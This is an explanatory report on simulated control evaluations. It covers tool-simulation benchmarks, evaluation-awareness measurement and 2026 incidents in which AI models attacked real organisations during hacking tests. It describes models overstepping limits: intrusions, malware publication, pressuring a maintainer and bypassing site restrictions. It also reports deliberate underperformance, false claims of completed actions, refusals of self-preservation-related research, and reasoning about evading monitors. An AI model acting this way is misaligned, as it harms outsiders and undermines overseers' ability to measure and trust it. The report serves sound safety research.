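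GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 49.6% correct, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved. Average accuracy across all 20 models was 43.5% when the command changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only objects that it named, and 5.1% when it also changed objects that it did not name, as when deleting a customer removes that customer's orders.

That last figure is not a fair estimate for everyday commands, because almost all the tasks in the group are long artificial audits in which a single wrong value fails the whole answer. Success also fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back, but the difference disappeared among tasks built from the same template, so the longer tasks may have been harder in other ways.

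AgentWorldBench, the benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, contains 2,170 moments from agents' runs on real systems. A language model compares each simulated reply with the real one and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Replies can earn partial credit, so the scores are not percentages of correct replies. The Qwen Team's own largest simulator had the best average, 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The top score was 68.5 for software engineering and 59.2 for command lines, but only 37.8 for web search, where a simulator has to reproduce the content of pages that keep changing.

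Special training raised the scores of both Qwen simulators on this benchmark, by 4 points for the larger and nearly 9 for the smaller. It is less clear how far the gain extends beyond this benchmark. Saban and colleagues tested only the smaller simulator, which solved 14.5% of their tasks and ranked 15th of 20 models.

These benchmark results don't contradict OpenAI's win rate, because the models in the benchmarks had to predict what a command would do without running it, while OpenAI's simulator could often run the command and check the result. This is a good reason for a company building a simulated control evaluation to run whatever it safely can and use a language model only for the rest.

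### Invented rules and lost changes

Some errors come from a model's general sense of how software behaves. Liu and colleagues describe a command that added three wildlife sightings to a database. The real program accepted the sightings, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75 degrees. Many real databases do check for duplicates and bad coordinates, so these rejections look sensible to anyone who hasn't read the code.

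Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, found the same problem in a simulation of Lark, a workplace collaboration platform. They took 50 real calls to its tools, half of which had succeeded, and recreated the conditions of each. Tools simulated from the documentation alone matched the real ones on whether a call should succeed in 58% of cases. They rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which the researchers attribute to invented constraints, and accepted eight of the 25 invalid ones. When a language model instead wrote simulation programs based on recorded calls and replies, the match rate rose to 94%. Such a program also applies the same rules every time, but its accuracy is limited by the recordings used to write it.

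Models also overlook information they have been given. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the stored data showed a task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark it complete because it was "already completed". Saban and colleagues describe a game in which the player had used up a crafting quota in earlier turns. Qwen 3.8 Max reported that the player had crafted another item, which would have been reasonable if the command had come first. The real game refused the command because of a limit set eleven turns earlier.

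A wrong value can be hard to notice because everything after it may be logically correct. In one of Saban and colleagues' long audits, Grok 4.6 lost track of a hidden number and used 262 instead of the true value, 89. It then applied all the rules correctly and denied a request that the real system would have allowed.

All three benchmarks test one reply at a time, after a correct history, so they do not measure how a simulator's own errors build up. If each reply is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, a run of *n* replies contains no errors with probability *q*ⁿ, which is about 37% for *q* = 0.99 and *n* = 100. Real errors are not independent, and many do no harm, but a simulator that is right 99% of the time could still introduce at least one false fact into most long runs.

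### Failures that a simulator passes

A simulator can also be right about a system's final state but wrong about what happens on the way there. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a smart-home simulator with real lights. The simulator marked all 240 light trials as passes, while a camera caught 42 failures that each lasted less than a second. The simulator was an ordinary program, so the failure counts are not direct evidence about language models.

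In five trials, an agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator marked all five as passes, but the camera showed the light still on each time. The light went off soon afterwards. The researchers had first checked that the camera reliably distinguished on from off, and they discarded a pilot session in which its exposure had drifted.

A safeguard's catch rate counts only the attempts it detects in time. A simulated deletion finishes as soon as the simulator writes its reply, but on the real system it might take a moment, or long enough for an engineer to stop it. Unless testers measure how long such commands take on the real system, the simulation can show that a monitor raised an alarm but not whether the alarm came soon enough.

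Zhan and colleagues also tried a second smart-home simulator, but it agreed with the first on every case that both covered, so it added no independent check. Different language models can also make the same mistake. Three of the models in Liu and colleagues' wildlife example reported the same nonexistent problem with the latitudes, and in another case four models made up the same wrong status for a piece of returned equipment. Asking a second model to confirm a simulated reply is therefore a poor substitute for running the command.

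### Where a reply must be correct

The Qwen Team's grading rules require an exact match for output that follows from the commands, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. The version number of a program that was already installed only has to be plausible, and a process number only needs the right format, because a computer assigns a new one each time.

When a language model imitates a computer system, its replies often only need to look real enough that the agent keeps working as it would in deployment. An unfamiliar but believable file name will rarely change the agent's behavior, but an inconsistent reply can.

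A control evaluation has to be stricter about some of the details that existed before the agent started, such as which accounts can open customer records. Even a plausible guess about those permissions could determine whether a harmful attempt succeeds. If the simulator wrongly denies access, the agent may give up, or it may keep trying and give the monitor more to detect, so the error could raise or lower the catch rate.

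Simulated replies need to give the monitor the same signs of trouble as real ones. If a real database prints a warning before it deletes a table and the simulated one doesn't, the monitor has less evidence in the test than it would in deployment. If the simulator adds warnings that a real system wouldn't print, the test is too easy. A high realism win rate on ordinary coding work doesn't rule out either fault, because such warnings may rarely appear in that work.

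The simulator must also reply to harmful commands. Four Claude models refused a total of 3,696 requests in Saban and colleagues' benchmark, almost always because of Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse, which can also block harmless security work. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the tasks and still came third. In a control evaluation, a refusal could end the run just as the agent attempted something harmful, leaving the testers without a result.

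The simulator's accuracy matters most when testers decide whether an attempt would have caused harm. If the simulator reports that a deletion succeeded when the real database would have blocked it, and the monitor doesn't flag it, the test records a safeguard failure even though a permission limit would have prevented the harm. Whether an attempt would have caused harm usually depends on only a few commands in a run, so testers can check those against the real permission settings or run them on a disposable copy of the database, without verifying every file listing.

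## Whether models can tell a simulation from real use

A simulated system can answer every command correctly and still look artificial. The repository may be suspiciously tidy, or the user may explain the task in more detail than a busy engineer would. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes from clues like these that it is in a test.

A model's recognition that it is in a simulation can distort the result in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. In a test of skill, it may hold back on purpose.

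### How researchers measure it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete a year of old backups. Before it runs the command, the agent may write in its reasoning that the request looks like a test. Researchers have a second language model search transcripts for such remarks and count the transcripts that contain one.

Researchers can also show the agent the transcript after the task and ask it whether the work came from a test or from real use.

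The agent may also reason that somebody probably reviews deletions, without considering whether the request is genuine. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The term covers reasoning about monitors, graders or rewards outside the scenario's story, even when the model is wrong about them. It comes from tabletop games, where a metagaming player uses knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

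A model's unprompted remarks about being tested give only a lower bound on its awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives two reasons: a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers often have access to only part of its reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, for example, GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 that the model does not always put into words.

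In a test that tempted OpenAI's o3 to falsify a log, the share of runs whose reasoning included metagaming fell from 54.9% late in one stage of training to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well or had stopped writing the metagaming down.

Asking a model whether it is being tested gives a figure closer to an upper bound on how often it recognises tests, because a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a correct answer doesn't show that the model had recognised the test while it was working. The bound also holds only if the model answers honestly, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether it does.

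Their own measurement asks each model up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript. If *v*ₖ is 1 when the answer to question *k* is "test" and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score over *K* questions is

*P*(eval) = (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₖ) / *K*, with the sum running over all *K* answers.

The researchers then calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A question that mentions testing may make a model answer "test" more often, but if it raises all the scores equally, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking doesn't change.

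In distinguishing 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones, 12 models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. So these models can often recognise a test, though far from always. The results also depend on how the questions are worded, and a fixed set of questions understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

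Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognizes a test without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This is limited evidence that the models recognized the tests, since the classifier could be using any difference between the two sets of prompts, whether or not the model treats it as a sign of a test.

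### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real conversations

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. The conventional tests included mathematics questions, coding tasks, and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 did the classifying.

| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Unprompted remark about an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
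| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The test figures in the second row cover only alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Williams and colleagues found no such remarks in tests of skill.

Conventional tests were easy to spot largely because of their format. GPT-5.2 cited exam-style questions and requests for a file named *solution.py*. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so the mistakes were reasonable.

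When GPT-5.2 replayed real conversations, its rate on every measure was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate, much closer than in any conventional test. But the model had few clues that it was in a simulation, because everything before the last reply was real and the earlier replies were its own. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was a somewhat harder case, because that model continued conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had made unprompted remarks about being in a test in 10.3 of every 100,000 replies. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 2.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 2.2.

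The match was less close for agents with simulated tools. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several models had done the original work, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism win rate, which was 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, fairly close to 50%.

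OpenAI also checked whether awareness explained GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour. It removed every task where either model had shown awareness, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could only remove tasks where awareness appeared in the written reasoning.

### A simulated AI company

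A model can recognize a simulation from its surroundings, such as an unconvincing tool reply, or from the task. In the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 case study, Souly and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of clue. They inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and built a copy of the agent with similar tools and standing instructions. They then used the copy to run Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as research assistants.

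The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research and in whether the assistant worked alone. In some, the research would change the assistant itself, which might give it a motive for sabotage. The institute confirmed no sabotage. The grading model's false positives mostly involved poor choices that the assistant had given a sensible reason for.

Only Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They objected, for example, to research that would make models less inclined to preserve themselves. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the simulation, when the researchers asked it to help format the descriptions of their scenarios.

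To test how realistic the simulated surroundings were, Souly and colleagues ran ordinary tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code through the simulation. They then showed models a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The models found the sabotage scenarios much easier to recognise as simulations, and they often mentioned the high stakes in their reasoning. The early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 12.7% when it didn't. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% and 26.5%. Many of these remarks were brief, and the model then carried on as if the work were real.

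The result on ordinary tasks is harder to interpret because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw simulated transcripts of its own work. Li and colleagues later found that the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and that every judge found Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The early Opus 4.5's simulated transcripts may therefore have seemed more realistic because of the model that wrote them, not because the simulation was better.

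Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does not spoil a test if the same tasks occur in deployment, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This favours simulated control evaluations, which take their tasks from the deployment. But the testers also add an instruction to cause harm, which nobody gives a deployed coding agent. That instruction is a strong clue that the model is being tested, however realistic the repository is.

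### Making a simulation more convincing

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tries two techniques on Petri, Anthropic's automated test. In a Petri audit, a language model called the auditor receives a short description of a situation, invents the details, plays the user and writes the tools' outputs.

Critique refinement uses extra computation to make everything the auditor writes, such as a message from a user, more realistic. A copy of the model being tested reads a draft and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of that model chooses the more realistic version. In the main experiment, the auditor started with four drafts and put each through two rounds of criticism. The four resulting drafts were then compared in a knockout, and only the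 winner went into the audit.

The second technique, DISH, is for coding agents, which run inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. Earlier researchers had imitated a harness, but Ahlqvist and colleagues ran each model in its developer's own harness, such as Claude Code, and intercepted the traffic so that the auditor could still control what the model saw.

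To measure the realism win rate, the researchers showed the audited model a full audit transcript and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. They ran critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and the harness on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12.

| Model | Varied scenarios, ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, ordinary audit | With real harness |
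|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Even at the highest of these figures, the model still identified the audit about three times in four. The harness improved every model's rate, but only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Adding four rounds of critique to the harness gave every model its highest rate in the coding scenarios, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

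The results also show how far apart the lower and upper bounds can be. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned testing even in ordinary audits, yet it identified about 99% of them when asked. For Opus 4.7 in the coding scenarios, adding critique refinement to the harness cut the grader's score for remarks about testing from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at those remarks might think the problem had gone away.

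These win rates look far worse than OpenAI's 42.6%, but the two studies compared different things. OpenAI's judge saw two endings to the same piece of work. Ahlqvist and colleagues mostly compared audits about sabotage or other wrongdoing with ordinary conversations, so a judge could tell them apart by subject alone.

They therefore also re-created 50 real Claude Code tasks, giving the auditor only the user's first message, and compared each re-creation with the original. Both techniques helped most models, but neither brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so something other than the task still revealed the simulation. OpenAI's simulator could use the original run and a copy of the code, which probably explains much of its advantage, though the judges and models also differed. A company testing safeguards around its own agent would probably gain more from using real files and records than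 from adding rounds of criticism.

### The cost of realism

An auditor can make its audit look real by leaving out the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a grader score how closely each audit kept to its intended purpose. With critique refinement, the score for audits of GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73, while scores for audits of the other models fell only modestly.

GPT-5.5's work as critic caused the drift. It mentioned the scenario's specific goal in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and the audits kept to their purpose again when Opus 4.8 replaced it. More rounds of criticism increased both realism and drift. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds raised the win rate from 9% to 34% but lowered the score for keeping to the purpose from 0.89 to 0.79. Drift alone does not explain the gains in realism, because they persisted in the scenarios where the auditor had kept to its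 purpose.

A simulated control evaluation could drift until the model has no opportunity to cause harm. If a session contains only routine bug fixes, testers can't use it to measure how often the safeguards catch harmful actions, even if the simulation is convincing.

The more realistic audits also brought out different misbehaviour. They were longer and less blunt, and built up to the harmful request more slowly. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.6 was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary audit made this clear at the start, and the model refused to help. In the more realistic version, the instructions resembled those of a legal online shop, and Sonnet 4.6 produced a ranked list of sellers before stopping itself a turn later.

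GPT-5.5 changed in the opposite direction. In another scenario, it monitored a power station's emissions and could alert the regulator. The ordinary audit included falsified figures, an order to stand down and a deadline an hour away, and GPT-5.5 sent a second alert despite the order. In the refined version, nobody ordered it to stand down and the manager could still be reached. GPT-5.5 sent one alert through the approved channel and left the remaining decisions to management.

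Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't. In one long office task, it reported sending a notice to two people although it had no email tool. The grader's overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5.

Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.6's awareness of being tested may have hidden some of its faults. That is possible, but the audits changed in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of awareness. A polite, gradual request might persuade Sonnet 4.6 even if it had detected the test.

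Critique refinement also lets the model help write its own test. To pass, the model could use its critiques to steer the auditor away from difficult situations. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they did not study it closely.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one experiment found that adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Another, on open models, found at most small effects on their answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes how Anthropic researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less inclined to mention testing. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed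 to tempt it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found, across 37 open models, that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't show how wrong the result is or in which direction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. Anthropic's system card for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, reports significantly more such remarks than in earlier models.

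### When testers have told the model to attempt harm

In a simulated control evaluation, the model is following an instruction to attempt harm. Much of the concern about awareness, that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested, therefore seems misplaced. On this argument, testers could even tell the model that the exercise is a test, as companies do with penetration testers.

The argument holds for willingness. Once a model has made an attempt, the testers don't need to know whether it would have done so on its own. A model may still refuse, but refusals are usually easy to see, and the testers can report them separately or use a model that complies.

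A model's effort is harder to verify. A penetration tester usually wants to find weaknesses, but a model that was really working against its developers would want to hide them, because a feeble attempt makes the safeguards look strong and could persuade the company to rely on them.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to incentives of this kind. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, though nobody had given it a goal that called for this. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when pushed to evade monitoring. Testers therefore can't assume they would notice a model underperforming, but the finding doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would do so without being pushed.

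How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose the safeguards catch 60% of full-strength attempts and 95% of half-hearted ones. If a fraction *h* of the attempts are half-hearted, the measured catch rate is

0.95*h* + 0.60(1 − *h*).

If one in ten attempts were half-hearted, the test would give a figure of 63.5%, which is a tolerable error. If half were, it would give 77.5%, and a company might reasonably decide differently based on that figure.

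Testers can look for weak effort by comparing the model's work on the harmful aim with its work on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If it writes excellent code but fails at a simple deletion, that suggests it is holding back. The comparison won't expose a model that holds back on both kinds of task, and comparable harmless tasks may be hard to find.

Even a model that makes its full effort may not act as it would in earnest. A model pursuing its own aim could wait months for a good opportunity, or give up when the risk of discovery seemed too high. The instructed model has to make its attempt during its assigned task, and it faces no consequences if it is discovered. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly in a test because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. Such a careless attempt would be easier to catch than a serious one. Some models have also mistaken the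 real internet for part of a test.

Metagaming is less of a defect in a control evaluation than in a test of good behaviour. A model that meant harm would presumably reason about who was watching, so a test in which it never considered the monitor would be unrealistic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found metagaming in ordinary use, in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. Testers need to give the model the same information about its overseers that the deployed agent would have. Its attempts at harm may be harder to catch than real ones if the simulation reveals more than that, and easier if the model wrongly concludes that nobody is watching.

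Instructing a model to attempt harm also doesn't stop the monitor, which is often a language model too, from recognising a simulation. Li and colleagues' judges could often recognise tests from transcripts alone, including some transcripts written by other models. A monitor with the same ability might flag anything that looks artificial more readily, and so catch attempts in the simulation that it would miss in deployment. Comparing how often it raises false alarms on simulated and original routine work would help to reveal this.

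## When safety tests reached real systems

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

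On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic halted its hacking tests the same day.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation, including four that hit the same one. That is about one run in 23,500, but the figure is a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real system it could reach, because most of Anthropic's hacking tests have no internet connection. The search was also incomplete. In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing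 else as serious.

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine belonging to an invented company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block misuse in its released products, to measure what the models could do. That makes sense in a sealed environment, but the connection was open, and Anthropic says the filters would have blocked the attacks. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

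### Signs that the targets were real

The three models in the July disclosure responded differently when evidence mounted that they had left the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden text on its assigned target and came across a real company with nearly the same name. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

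Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for up to an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took for an invented date.

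An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for another target, concluded after long deliberation that the internet it could see was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

This model was the newest of the three. Anthropic said in July that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Later replays of the incidents justified that warning. Anthropic gave a model the record up to a chosen point, sometimes with an edit, and let it continue. When the research model restarted from the point where it had originally backed off, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its good behaviour in the real incident may have been luck.

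The replays suggest that Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when Anthropic inserted a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

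Mythos 5's behavior was harder to change. Separate copies of the model, reviewing each tool reply in isolation, classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. More signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be, but did not significantly change its actions. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

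In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The operational failures still mattered a great deal. In every replay where Anthropic told the research model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model quit within four turns of losing its target. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit after breaking its own target, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. The model tried to quit seven more times, and in the meantime attacked somebody else's machine.

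One weakness of the replays is that they start from a record in which the model has often already misbehaved, so a model that keeps attacking may partly be continuing that pattern. Anthropic found some evidence of this. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Another weakness is that a Claude model writes the tool replies in the longer replays.

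### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes what happened when the institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

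In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

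These counts are less reliable than they look because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also affected each other, since one agent left messages and accounts on a public site that later agents found and used. Something similar may have happened to Opus 4.7, which found traces of earlier intruders in the real company's system. Anthropic suspects those intruders were other AI agents. A test on the live internet can therefore distort the results of later tests as well as put outsiders at risk.

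The agents used the access they already had, and none broke out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment that should keep its actions away from real systems. AISI had not told them to stay off the internet or to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

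The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic through general network monitoring on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Nobody was watching the exercise itself as it ran. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

The agent's beliefs are less clear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that the site it was using was probably the real one. It still seems to have concluded that the developers it found there were part of the exercise.

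### Replaying the attack in a simulation

AISI returned to that question in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) re-created the exercise as a simulation, which put nobody at risk, and studied what the model did and how it justified its actions. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

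Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 continued the attack even when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk.

The result is disturbing, but the statement about the target was false, since the researchers had simulated the person too. A model that disbelieved it would have had no reason to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues can reply that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The strength of that reply depends on whether the answers reveal what the model believed while it was acting. Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. When it asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about the July incident, the model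 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators wouldn't read the reply.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model mentions in its reasoning that it is in one. Their argument is a good one, because the same reasoning had accompanied attacks on real people in July. Anthropic considers the behaviour less worrying when the simulation is easy to recognise, for instance because a language model has obviously written the messages. Under either position, evaluators can use simulations to find out that a problem exists, but estimating how often it would occur in real use is a separate question.

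AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replay from one point in the AISI record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

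Anthropic has some evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and gave it extra tasks that rewarded respect for boundaries. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But those scores also came from simulated scenarios, so the copy could have improved only because it became better at recognising tests.

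AISI now also studies new models this way. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Whatever this finding implies about real use, simulation allowed AISI to reach it without involving another maintainer.

### Ordinary tasks on live websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also misbehaved on live websites outside hacking exercises, which encourage a model to look for ways around obstacles. These incidents happened during other evaluations and in internal use, and several of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government bodies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of the cases as persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction. Mythos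 Preview, for example, hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to complete its calculations.

In one partly simulated test, an unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form to fill in. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the form on the real site, which was only one step away from the copy.

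Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months after Haiku sent it, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

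Anthropic considers the harm from these cases minimal, but it responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the ban will last until Anthropic establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has moved some public tests offline and dropped others. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in a trial, but this is a fairly weak test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

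A permanent ban would be hard to defend. Customers will use these agents on the web, and if nobody tests an agent there before its release, they will discover its faults on systems that matter to them. A simulated web is also a poor replacement so far, because the Qwen Team's simulator did worst on web search when compared with real replies. Anthropic had asked in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its dangers, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a similar appeal from the company after AISI's incident.

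The objection is weaker against a proposal to delay online testing. The hacking tests ran without the protections that customers' agents have, so they combined the most permissive version of a model with real targets. A developer could first measure a model's raw skill in a sealed environment, then test it online with the safeguards on and somebody watching. The online test would still expose other people's systems to an agent that might misbehave, but no more than releasing the model would.

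### Sealed sandboxes and stated limits

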